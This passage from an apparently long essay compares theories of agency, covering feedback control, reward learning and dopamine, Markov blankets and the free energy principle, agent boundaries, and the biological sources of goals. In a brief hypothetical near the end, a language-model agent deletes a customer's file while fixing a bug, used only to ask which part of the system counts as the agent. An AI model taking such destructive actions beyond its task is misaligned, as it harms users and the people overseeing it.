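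This is a problem for psychologists who present a stimulus and record the response. If Chip steers well, the movements of the wheel almost exactly counter the wind, so a record of them mostly shows what the wind did. The same problem arises with the heater. Its output rises by 0.083 for every degree that the outside temperature falls, and making the heater three times as strong raises that figure only to 0.094. Both numbers are close to 0.1, the rate at which the room leaks heat, so we learn more about the walls than about the heater from its response.

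Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* similarly criticizes neuroscience, where the usual methods assume that causes run only from input to output. In a feedback loop they run in a circle, since what Chip sees affects the steering, which in turn affects what Chip sees. Powers and his followers therefore recommend guessing which variable an animal is controlling, disturbing it gently and checking whether the animal cancels the disturbance. This is a good experimental method whether or not one accepts the wider theory.

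The wider theory is that all purposeful behaviour works this way. In *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken presents it as a hierarchy of feedback systems, in which each level acts by adjusting the set points of the level below. The traveller's highest set point might be arriving in Lisbon by the tenth. This sets a lower one, having a ticket, which in turn sets one for the position of the cursor on the airline's website.

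The feedback account is convincing for the cursor but much less convincing for the trip to Lisbon. In March the traveller is a thousand miles from Lisbon, and she will still be a thousand miles away in May, however well she books. The size of the error doesn't help her choose between a cheap flight that a strike may cancel and a slow train that will probably run. She has to estimate how each would turn out and weigh money against risk. *Purpose, feedback and homeostasis* describes a debate in the 1950s about whether feedback really explained purposive behaviour or only restated older ideas in new words. Feedback explains a good deal when we can measure the loop, as with the tremor. But when the traveller chooses between the flight and the train, "reducing the error" seems to be little more than a new name for getting what she wants.

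### Sutton's common model

The reward view starts with choices like hers. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, looks for what psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience have in common when they study decisions. Sutton includes a feature only if there is at least an argument that it matters to many or all of these fields. He also excludes anything that depends on our particular world, including vision, physical objects, three-dimensional space, language and other agents.

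This leaves an agent and a world that exchange three signals. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may be incomplete, and a reward, which is a single number. It then sends back an action. The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards. Sutton uses these terms partly because each field has its own. Psychologists speak of an organism that receives stimuli, and control engineers of a controller that receives the state of a "plant".

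The agent has four parts, which the rat in the box can illustrate. *Perception* condenses everything the rat has observed and done into a summary of its present situation, such as that the lever is within reach and the tray is empty. The *policy* turns this summary into an action. The *value function* estimates, rather like an intuition, how much reward will follow from the present situation. The *transition model* predicts which situation would follow from each possible action. The rat can use these predictions to compare actions without carrying them out, which Sutton calls planning. A rat without a transition model could still press the lever from habit, and psychologists have experiments that distinguish habit from planning.

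Sutton admits that few agents have all four parts in a developed form. The thermostat has at most crude perception and a policy. Sutton also admits that the model does not account for curiosity or exploration.

Sutton also considers the simpler idea that a goal is a state to reach, but finds it too narrow. It can't describe a goal of keeping something as it is, or specify how much delay is worth accepting for more certainty. Sums of reward can do both. They can even express the heater's goal, if its reward at each step is minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 20°.

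### How future rewards add up

If an agent goes on for ever, the sum of its rewards may be infinite, and most agents prefer a reward now to the same reward later. Researchers commonly deal with both problems by multiplying each reward by a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The total is then:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a rat can have 5 units of food now or 8 units after three steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the 8 units are worth 8 × 0.9³ = 5.83 now, so the rat should wait. With a factor of 0.8, they are worth only 4.10, so it should take the 5 units. The two options are equal at a factor of about 0.855.

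An agent does not need to add up the whole future every time it acts. The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value V of a situation *s* to the values of the situations *s′* that could come next:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a situation is the immediate reward of the best available action plus the discounted average value of the situations that action can lead to, where P is the probability of each. For the waiting rat, the value is 5.83 at the start, then 6.48, then 7.2, and finally 8 when the food arrives. Each number is 0.9 times the next, so a rat that knows the value one step ahead can choose as well as one that foresees all three steps.

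The traveller's choice depends heavily on the discount. If she discounted by 0.9 a day, a holiday ninety days away would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of its full value, and she would never book. At 0.99 a day, it would keep about 40 per cent of its value. The same equation applies to people and rats, but the discount has to be found by experiment.

An agent that does not know the values can learn them from its mistakes. After each step, it calculates a *prediction error*:

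δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the rat values the start at 5 and the next situation at 6.48. No food has come yet, but the error is 0.9 × 6.48 − 5 = 0.83, so the rat should raise its estimate for the start. Over many trials, these updates carry information about the food back to the earliest event that predicts it.

### Dopamine

The best evidence that brains do something like this comes from cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the prediction error with recordings from such cells in monkeys. When a drop of juice came unexpectedly, the cells fired a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired a burst at the signal and none at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the cells went quiet when it was due. The prediction error follows the same pattern, since it is positive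 for unexpected juice, zero for fully expected juice and negative when expected juice doesn't come.

Sutton calls the theory extremely influential, and it is the closest either core model has come to giving biologists and engineers a shared explanation. The match was less surprising because the algorithm's inventors had animal learning partly in mind and the monkey recordings already existed. A later case is stronger because a discovery about software led to a new and correct prediction about animals. In 2017 engineers found that game-playing programs did better when they learned the whole range of rewards they might receive instead of only the average. Programs can do this by using many predictors, some optimistic and some pessimistic. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues looked for a similar spread in the dopamine cells of mice and found it. The same reward raised the firing of some cells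 and lowered that of others.

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the whole account. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from an important event to work out what tends to come before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In one of their tests, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to each drop grew as the mice got used to receiving sugar there, whereas it should have stayed level or fallen if dopamine signalled prediction errors.

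Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment that favoured prediction errors. Mice learned that a smell predicted a reward, and then began to receive extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the smell shrank if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if a different smell came before them. The backward-looking model could not explain this result, but a prediction-error model could, though only if it represented the time between trials in a suitable way.

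That condition protects the prediction-error account but also weakens it, because researchers can reconcile the account with many conflicting results by changing what counts as a situation. Namboodiri's group has also reported that mice learn as much from a few widely spaced rewards as from up to twenty times as many in the same period. If each reward simply corrected the last estimate, one would expect more rewards to produce more learning. By the start of 2026 neither account had displaced the other. Both sides accept that dopamine helps animals learn what leads to reward, but they disagree about which calculation it reflects.

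### Where the reward model strains

Sutton places the source of reward in the world because the agent cannot directly control it. This is easy to picture for a program, whose reward may be a line of code that an engineer wrote. It is odd for a rat, because the signals that make food rewarding arise in its own gut and brain. To keep reward outside the agent, we would have to draw the agent's boundary somewhere inside the animal. Feedback models have a similar problem with the source of the goal. When a driver presses a button at 65 miles an hour, that speed, according to *The Things We Do*, "somehow becomes" the cruise control's goal.

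Another objection is that some goals may not be expressible as sums of rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) challenges, among other claims, the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals can be expressed this way. Citing a proof by Michael Bowling and colleagues, the paper explains that a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four are the standard conditions for rational choice under risk. The fifth concerns time, and roughly requires that adding the same event before two possible futures shrinks the difference in value between them by the discount factor and changes nothing else.

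People break some of these conditions for understandable reasons. One of the five requires an agent, given any two outcomes, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Abel and colleagues doubt that we can always rank happiness against justice, or even a walk on the beach against breakfast. Another condition fails in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If u(1), u(5) and u(0) are the values of the three prizes, the certain million is better on average only when 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). The second choice requires the opposite, so no set of values yields both.

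Economists have often answered that these people are making a mistake. That answer works for someone designing an agent, but a theory meant to describe people has to cover the choices they actually make. Abel and colleagues think reinforcement learning is a good candidate for a general science of agents. They do not want to abandon reward, but they want researchers to know what they give up when they write a goal as a single number. They also point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. Sutton's four parts are one attempt at such a model.

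### Joining the two: reward as a return to the set point

The most obvious trouble with treating a food pellet as worth a fixed number of units is that a full rat doesn't want it. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a remedy called *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, after homeostasis, the body's habit of keeping variables such as temperature and water within narrow limits. They gave each variable a set point and defined a quantity D, the drive, that grows with the body's distance from its set points. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

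r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose that only food matters, that D is the square of the distance from the set point, and that a pellet supplies one unit. For a rat that is 4 units short, the pellet is worth 16 − 9 = 7. For a rat that is 1 unit short, it is worth 1. For a rat at its set point, it is worth −1, because eating it would take the rat past that point.

Putting this reward into the discounted sum shows how the two core models fit together. Most of the terms combine, leaving:

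G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The rat cannot change D₀, its present distance from the set point, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping later distances small, as a feedback controller does. Without the discount, the total would depend only on the first and last distances, and a rat that nearly starved in between could earn as much reward as one that ate regularly.

Unlike the room's heater, the combined model can also act before there is any error. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. After repeated injections that follow the same signal, rats start to warm themselves at the signal, before the alcohol cools them. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an artificial rat learned to do the same, overheating slightly to prevent a larger drop later.

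Rats' willingness to work for saccharin is harder to explain, because saccharin tastes sweet but contains no energy, so it doesn't reduce a shortage of food. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal estimates a food's effect on its body from the taste, and that saccharin's sweetness makes this estimate wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the model harder to refute, since any unexpected preference can be attributed to a bad estimate.

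The combination also works only for goals that have a set point. We can write any set point as a reward, as with the heater, but many rewards have no set point. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible, for example, has no target bank balance. *E. coli* poses the same problem. Feedback inside the cell returns its tumbling to the ordinary rate, but the cell's drift towards food has no target concentration.

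A theory that covers all five cases should therefore probably begin with feedback in its loosest form, in which an action's results affect the next action, and add reward where an agent has to choose between options or balance several needs. Beginning with reward would mean attributing to the thermostat a value function it doesn't need. Explaining the language-model agent requires some of both. It works in a loop of testing and editing, and its developers may have used rewards to train the underlying model. But it usually receives no reward while it is fixing the bug, and it has no need like hunger that a passing test would relieve.

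## Drawing the line between agent and surroundings

Both core models assume a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, but neither includes a rule for locating it. A feedback controller corrects for disturbances from outside, and a reward learner receives observations from a world beyond its direct control.

The most useful place to draw the line depends on what we want to explain, and it often isn't the skin. A blind man who walks with a stick feels the kerb at the tip of the stick, not in his palm. We should count the stick as part of what he senses with when we explain how he avoids obstacles, but as an object he had to get to know when we explain how he learned to use it. An ant colony raises a different difficulty, because it can find a short route to food although no ant compares the routes, and the scent trail that records the result lies on the ground, outside every ant.

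The line is even harder to draw for a program that picks its moves with a random-number generator. The same run of the same code can be described as a program acting at random, if the generator is part of the program, or as a program following a fixed rule for responding to the numbers it reads, if the generator is part of the surroundings.

### What changes when the line moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that, in reinforcement learning, where we draw the line is more than a question of words. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink each screen image first. We can treat the shrinking as part of the world or as the first step of the agent's perception. Suppose two screens come up equally often, lead to rewards of 1 and 0, and look identical after shrinking. If the shrinking is part of the agent, there are two situations, worth 1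 and 0. If it is part of the world, there is one situation, worth 0.5. The program behaves the same way under both descriptions, but whether it has learned the right values depends on which description we use.

The best policy can change as well. In a simplified version of one of Jiang's examples, a player walks down the left or the right corridor and then chooses between a red cup and a blue cup, one of which hides a coin. The coin is under the red cup 90 per cent of the time after the left corridor and 60 per cent of the time after the right.

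If we draw the line at the screen, which shows only closed cups, the best policy is to go left and choose red. If we instead draw it at the computer's memory, the screen counts as part of the agent's poor eyesight. The memory includes the state of the random-number generator, which already determines where the coin will be. With that information, an agent following the best policy finds the coin every time, so it doesn't matter which corridor it takes.

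This can mislead engineers. Some planning programs try out moves by copying a game's memory, playing ahead and restoring the copy, which amounts to using the second boundary. Engineers have trained other programs to imitate such planners. In the cup game, a learner that sees only the screen could learn nothing useful about the corridors, because the planner it imitates has no reason to prefer either corridor.

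Where we draw the line affects the standard we compare a given policy against, but not the average score the policy earns from the start of the game. So the claim "this rat is behaving optimally" is incomplete until we specify what information counts as available to the rat, which is one of the choices that make up an observer's reference frame.

### Friston's free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to find the boundary in the system itself. He starts from the *Markov blanket*, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for networks of variables linked by probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains such networks with a burglar alarm that responds to movement, which a cat or a burglar may cause. The movement "screens off" the cat from the alarm, meaning that once you know something moved,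 learning that it was the cat does not change the odds that the alarm went off.

A Markov blanket screens off everything inside it from everything outside it. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, the condition is:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives us no further information about the outside. Friston divides the blanket into *sensory* states, which the outside affects directly but the inside does not, and *active* states, which the inside affects directly but the outside does not.

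Anything that lasts must keep returning to a limited range of states, since random disturbances would otherwise scatter it, so some states are common for it and others are rare. A state's *surprisal*, −ln p, measures how rare it is, where p is the state's probability. We can therefore describe anything that lasts as tending to move towards states of low surprisal.

Friston then connects this to belief. For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a set of probabilities for the external states, so the two correspond, roughly as the height of mercury in a thermometer corresponds to temperature. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, treat the internal state as encoding a belief and its changes as updates to that belief. On this view, anything that exists "is actively seeking evidence for its existence".

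*Variational free energy* puts surprisal and belief into one quantity. For a sensory state s:

F = −ln p(s) + D[ q(η) ‖ p(η | s) ]

The first term is the surprisal of the sensory state. In the second, q(η) is the belief that the internal states encode, and p(η | s) is the belief that follows from s by the rules of probability. D measures how far apart the two beliefs are and is never negative. Perception lowers F by bringing q(η) closer to p(η | s), and action lowers it by changing what the agent senses.

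The resulting account of behaviour is called *active inference*. It needs no separate reward because it treats preferences as expectations that the agent acts to fulfil. For example, a person whose model gives a high probability to being warm will put on a coat when cold. An agent chooses between plans by comparing the free energy it expects from each. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) describes this behaviour as seeking both preferred outcomes and information. Active inference therefore covers exploration, which Sutton's model leaves out.

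### What this adds for *E. coli*

*Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* treats a bacillus's cell membrane and actin filaments as its Markov blanket. In *E. coli*, the receptors are natural candidates for the blanket's sensory part and the flagella for its active part.

Suppose food is either increasing or decreasing along the cell's path, and the cell's model gives "increasing" a probability of 0.8. The receptors signal "increasing" 90 per cent of the time when food is increasing and 20 per cent when it is decreasing. A signal of "decreasing" then has a probability of 0.24 and a surprisal of 1.43. When it arrives, the probability that food is increasing should fall from 0.8 to one third. Until the internal state updates to match, the second term adds 0.46, and F is 1.89. After the update, F is 1.43, and only a different signal can lower it further. If the cell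 tumbles and then swims in a better direction, the signal changes to "increasing" and F falls to 0.27.

This handles something that set points could not, because the cell expects an increase rather than a particular concentration. But the 0.8 is a preference we chose to fit the behaviour, not a fact about the water, and a reward for swimming towards food would predict the same behaviour. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) points out that even a simple feedback system can seem to make inferences if the observer supplies the model.

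Horibe and Suzuki also describe a better candidate for prediction inside the cell. When the temperature rises, *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration before the drop in oxygen that usually follows. If the usual pattern reverses, the bacteria can evolve a weaker link between temperature and these genes. The cell is using temperature as evidence that oxygen will drop, though the link comes from evolution and not from learning by the individual cell.

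### Real boundaries or lines on a map

Bruineberg and colleagues think that Friston's followers have mistaken a modelling tool for a part of the world. They compare Pearl's blankets to the contour lines on a map, which are useful but do not exist on the mountain. They propose calling the supposedly real boundaries "Friston blankets" and argue that these need a separate justification.

Their main example is a simulation Friston published in 2013 of particles drifting in a fluid. Friston selected the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and traced their blanket through the network of connections. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this is unsurprising when forces act only at short range. They add that the network depends on which forces Friston counted as connections and how strong those forces had to be.

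They also consider the knee-jerk reflex. Certain neurons in the spine fire when a doctor's hammer hits the tendon or when the patient's brain sends a command. Under Pearl's rules, a variable's blanket includes its causes, its effects and any other causes of those effects. If the brain's command is the inside, the hammer is therefore part of the patient's blanket. A more detailed model that includes the nerve from the tendon would put the hammer outside the blanket. Where the blanket lies depends on how detailed the model is.

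*The empire strikes back* (2021) responds that the two kinds of Markov blanket are one construct in different mathematical settings, and that we can use the free energy principle as a tool without claiming that blankets are real. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) prefer a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries. Treating blankets as tools answers the charge of confusion, but it means that we choose an agent's boundary rather than discover it.

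### Influence is not the same as independence

Other objections concern the mathematics. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found two different definitions of a blanket in Friston's work and proved that neither implies the other. One requires the inside and outside to influence each other only through the blanket. The other is the independence formula above.

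The outside and inside of a system can stay correlated at a fixed boundary value even when all influence between them passes through the boundary. In a simple model, three quantities represent the outside, boundary and inside. Each decays towards zero at rate 1 and receives equal random noise. The outside pushes the boundary at rate 1, and the boundary pushes the inside at the same rate. At a fixed boundary value, the outside and inside have a correlation of about −0.04, compared with 0.18 when the boundary varies. Some correlation remains because the outside and inside carry traces of the boundary's history that its present state does not contain. If neighbours instead push each other equally in both directions, gently enough to keep the system stable, the correlation at a fixed boundary value is exactly zero.

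Biehl and colleagues also gave counterexamples in which both definitions hold but the original step from blankets to inference fails. Friston and colleagues replied that some of the criticisms were correct but that none undermined the principle. They wrote that it applies only when both definitions hold as a result of few states influencing each other directly, which early versions had not made explicit. They added that the beliefs correspond to average internal states, another point that the original paper had left out. These repairs are reasonable, but they mean that the principle no longer covers everything that lasts. The objections don't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, so psychologists can still use active inference to model a rat's choices.

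In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues checked the conditions in simple linear systems. The conditions held only for a narrow range of settings, which required a symmetry between perception and action that is very unusual in living things. Aguilera and colleagues also objected that a system's average tendency may reveal little about what it does next. For example, a population may act on average in ways that spread its genes, but what one animal does depends on its own history.

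*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) accepts most of these derivations but conjectures that a version about whole paths through time would avoid the problem. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. *One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) cites a proof that departures from a perfect blanket shrink towards zero as systems grow, and allows for "soft" blankets that leak a little. But if nearly every large system has a blanket, finding one is very weak evidence that the system is an agent.

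### Candles, pendulums and chemical spots

Vicente Raja and colleagues called this problem the "Markov blanket trick". Once we impose a blanket on a system, we can redescribe almost any behaviour as inference. For example, two pendulum clocks on one beam can gradually fall into step. They influence each other through the beam, and we could describe each clock as predicting the other.

Critics first used candle flames as examples of things without a Markov blanket, since gas constantly flows through a flame and its edge moves. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes the problem to the assumption that blankets stay put, and proposes blankets that can move. Organisms also exchange matter with their surroundings, so this change may well allow them to have blankets, but it allows flames to have them too.

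Defenders can answer that a blanket is only the first requirement. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* separates inert things, which have no active states, from active ones. It also describes "strange" things, whose active states do not directly influence their internal states. The internal states of a strange thing have to infer its actions from what it senses, and this inference gives rise to behaviour that resembles planning. A theory along these lines could exclude the candle, but only by adding requirements beyond the blanket.

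Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, directly tested the blanket condition in a simulation of two chemicals that form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete for material and die. Pearson used about 96,000 observations of spots to measure how much information the inside of a spot gave about its immediate surroundings, on a scale where zero means none. The figure rose from 0.075 to 0.130 when Pearson took account of the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge. Under the blanket condition, it should have dropped to about zero.

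The burglar alarm example helps to explain the rise. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and the two are normally unrelated. But if you know the alarm sounded and there was no surge, movement becomes more likely. The flow across a spot's edge also depends on both sides, so once the flow is fixed, each side gives information about the other. Using the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow lowered the figure, but only to 0.061.

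A band of surrounding fluid about as thick as a spot's radius screened off the spot from everything beyond it. But empty patches of fluid could also be screened off, with a band a third thinner. Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots, which rose before each division and fell afterwards, although the equations involve no inference. The test is limited because it used averages at single moments and a simulation without the random noise that Friston's theory assumes. Even so, it suggests that neither a thick blanket nor a free energy that behaves this way is good evidence of an agent.

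The two sides still disagreed in 2026. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) gives the principle's generality as the main criticism of it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses blankets only to describe an organisation that an organism must already have, and denies that having a blanket makes a system alive or an agent. Other researchers continue to use blankets as boundaries. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argued that small blankets can combine into larger ones, and *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) extends this idea to colonies and social groups. If so, an ant and its colony each have a blanket, and we still have to decide whether to study the ant or the colony.

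### Which part of a language-model system is the agent?

Suppose the language-model agent deletes a customer's file while fixing the bug. Four things might count as the agent that did it.

| Candidate | Questions it suits | Effect of copying or restarting |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers that training produced | Could the same fault appear for every user? | None, because every copy has the same weights |
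| One running instance | What information did it have when it deleted the file? | A copy is a second agent from then on, and a restart ends the first |
| The character it presents | What can a user expect from one session to the next? | It continues if the new session presents the same character |
| The model with its tools and memory | Can it finish the job, and will it find another way if something blocks it? | It depends on whether the memory and files come back too |

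When explaining goal-directed behaviour, it is usually best to count a model's tools as part of the agent, because without them the model only turns text into more text and can't run a test or edit a file. The weights alone are a better choice for finding out whether retraining would remove a fault.

Markov blankets don't help us choose where to draw the line. During a single call to a language model, the rest of the world affects the calculation only through the input text, so that text is a nearly perfect blanket. But a pocket calculator's keys are a nearly perfect blanket in the same way, and we could draw similar blankets around the agent's whole loop or the machine it runs on.

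Where we draw the line around an agent matters more for machines than for animals because machines can be copied. A developer can start a thousand instances from the same saved state, and each has an equal claim to be the continuation of the original. If they all approve a piece of code, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent reviewers, because the instances have the same weights and probably the same blind spots. They are close to being one agent when we weigh their agreement, but they are separate agents when we ask which of them deleted a file.

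A dividing bacterium is the nearest living parallel to copying a program, but nobody can return a bacterium to an earlier state. Developers routinely do this with software, though what they restore depends on where they draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Jiang notes that restoring a program's memory and replaying its past observations both reset it, but for different boundaries. A developer who reloads the agent's conversation restores what the agent had read and written, but not the customer's missing file.

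Two works address what makes something the same AI agent over time. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability, looks for continuity in the pursuit of goals. It compares this to theories that base a person's identity on psychology, and notes that AI systems have little physical continuity. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent built on one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model does not remember earlier sessions, so other software gives it a written identity, including eleven values, and retrieves relevant memories. None of this changes the weights, and the design does not depend on a particular model. Ada could therefore keep its identity document and memories after a change of model, but the same weights without them would not be Ada.

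Continuity of goals suits a theory of agents better than continuity of character, because an agent could keep Ada's manner while pursuing a quite different goal. But using goals to find a system's boundary seems circular, since we can't infer the goal until we know which behaviour belongs to the system. We can instead guess a boundary and test it, much as Powers recommended for controlled variables. For example, we could stop the agent halfway through the bug fix and restart it, once with its notes and once without. If it resumes the work only with the notes, then they are part of the agent for that goal.

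## Saying where an agent's goals come from

A user supplied the goal in the notes that let a language-model agent resume a bug fix, and whoever turned the dial chose the thermostat's target of 20 degrees. Nobody gave *E. coli* the goal of finding food, and a cell that never finds any will die. This difference is the chief obstacle to one theory for living and digital systems. A feedback loop can describe all three without showing whose standard defines success.

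In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that only systems that determine their own goals are agents. Organisms do this, but a machine's goals are derivative because its designer fixes them. To apply this distinction, we need a way to recognise an intrinsic norm, a standard of success that a system has through its own organisation. One group of theories identifies such norms by what the system does to stay in existence, and another by the history that produced it.

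### Goals from self-maintenance

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is a network of processes that produces the components it needs to keep running. They called this *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. A cell's reactions make the fatty molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the cell's chemicals close enough together to keep reacting. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own machinery and buildings.

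Maturana and Varela at first denied that such systems have purposes, because they thought purposes belonged only to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis also does not account for doing better or worse. A cell either still produces itself or has stopped, so the definition does not distinguish a thriving cell from one about to burst. Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, the ability to detect a drift towards breakdown and correct it in time.

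In *Biological Autonomy* (2015), Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio describe the circle in terms of constraints. A constraint steers a process without being used up by it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and is still there afterwards. But enzymes decay, and to make new ones the cell needs other constraints, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins. Ribosomes decay too, and making them takes enzymes. Moreno and Mossio call this mutual dependence *closure of constraints*. A candle flame lacks it because the flame melts the wax it burns but does not make the wick.

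A cell has ribosomes partly because ribosomes make the proteins that keep the cell going, and a cell that keeps going makes more ribosomes. This circle gives us a reason to talk about goals, because what a part does helps explain why the part exists. On this account, what the part does is therefore its function, and the goal that all the functions serve is the continued existence of the whole.

### The three conditions of 2009

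Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turned these ideas into a test with three conditions.

The first condition is *individuality*, which requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form one "workplace" only because an observer groups them together. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, the observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on for ever. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a network in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other and would run down without the others. Sunlight can sustain such a network without belonging to it, because the sun does not depend on the network.

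*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of its activity. This is harder to define than it seems. We can't just ask who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird gets most of it from the wind, and gliding is still something the bird does. Nor can we rely on statistics about what influences what. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in nearly the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at what changes the terms of the interaction. In simplified form, with S for the state of the system and E for the state of its environment:

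dS/dt = F(S, E)  
dE/dt = G(S, E)  
Δp = H(S)

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. In the third, the system changes *p*, a condition that shapes how the two sides affect each other. For example, *p* could be whether the diver's feet are on rock, which the diver changes by jumping. When a mother cat pulls her kitten closer to warm it, the kitten benefits, but the mother changes the distance, so the kitten is not the agent in that interaction. The test applies to one interaction at a time, so the kitten may still be an agent when it crawls towards her.

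*Normativity* requires the system to regulate the interaction by its own norms. A Parkinson's tremor meets the other two conditions, since it comes from the person's own body, but it serves none of the person's norms. Norms also make failure possible, which is why a hungry animal can fail to find food but a planet can't fail to obey gravity.

### *E. coli* and the thermostat

*E. coli* seems to pass easily. It makes its own membrane and enzymes. It changes where it swims by reversing its flagella, and swimming brings it the food that keeps its metabolism going.

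However, the bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent swims in a way that depends on its metabolism, and much of *E. coli*'s swimming does not. In the 1960s Julius Adler found that the cells swim towards some chemicals they cannot use as food, because their receptors respond to the molecule and not to any benefit from it. Most later research treated the swimming as independent of metabolism. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) used a simulated cell to show that even a very simple metabolism can guide movement directly. Experiments suggest that *E. coli* uses both methods.

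The 2009 definition counts a change in behaviour as adaptive only if it contributes to the system's maintenance. Taken literally, this implies that a cell swimming towards a useless chemical is not acting, though it seems more natural to say that it is acting and failing. We could require only that such behaviour *usually* helps, but then we would need to know which circumstances count as usual. The obvious candidates are those in which the cell's receptors evolved, which would make the definition depend on evolutionary history.

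The thermostat arguably meets the condition of interactional asymmetry, since it switches the boiler on, which changes how the room warms and cools. It fails the individuality condition because it makes none of its parts. It also fails the normativity condition, because if the owner turns the dial from 20 degrees to 5, it regulates the room at 5 just as readily and is no better or worse off.

Suppose a thermostat had circuits that would crack in freezing weather. By heating the room, it would preserve itself, which looks like having a stake in the result. Defenders of the self-maintenance account can reply that it still isn't *precarious*, because if we switch it off and leave it in a warm drawer, it will probably still work in ten years. A warm, active bacterium, by contrast, stays intact only by constantly replacing proteins that break down and pumping back ions that leak through its membrane.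 Laboratories do keep *E. coli* in freezers for years, but a frozen cell isn't acting, just as a switched-off thermostat isn't.

On this account, failure matters to the system because its existence is precarious. What the bacterium does now affects whether there will be a bacterium later. Saying that dying is *bad for* the bacterium is a further claim, and anyone who thinks that only creatures with feelings have interests will not accept it. A theory of agents can rely on the weaker claim that some events keep the cell's organisation going and others end it, regardless of who observes them. This gives us a standard of success that nobody had to assign.

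### Goals from a history of selection

In 1984, the philosopher Ruth Millikan instead defined a thing's *proper function* by its history. It is roughly what earlier things of the same kind did that explains why they were copied. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive and have children, so pumping is the heart's function. A thing can have a proper function even if things of its kind rarely perform it. For example, the proper function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all of them fail to do so.

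This resolves the case of the bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical. Its receptors exist because earlier receptors led cells to food, so that is their function, even though they fail to perform it here. We can identify that function without asking whether this particular swim helps the cell.

Something can have a function without having a goal. A heart, for example, does not look for another way to move blood when an artery is blocked. But if a system's behaviour is goal-directed, we could identify the goal from its history of selection. The idea extends to learning, because a rat keeps pressing a lever partly because of what earlier presses produced. It may also extend to training. Developers repeatedly adjust a language model's weights to improve its score, so the resulting tendencies exist partly because of their effects. Millikan's basic notion of function involves copying,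 whereas training mostly alters a single set of weights. Other philosophers require only that a process keep some variants and discard others, and training fits this requirement more easily. If they are right, evolution and training can both confer goals, and a theory of agents could treat bacteria and software alike.

### Where each account breaks down

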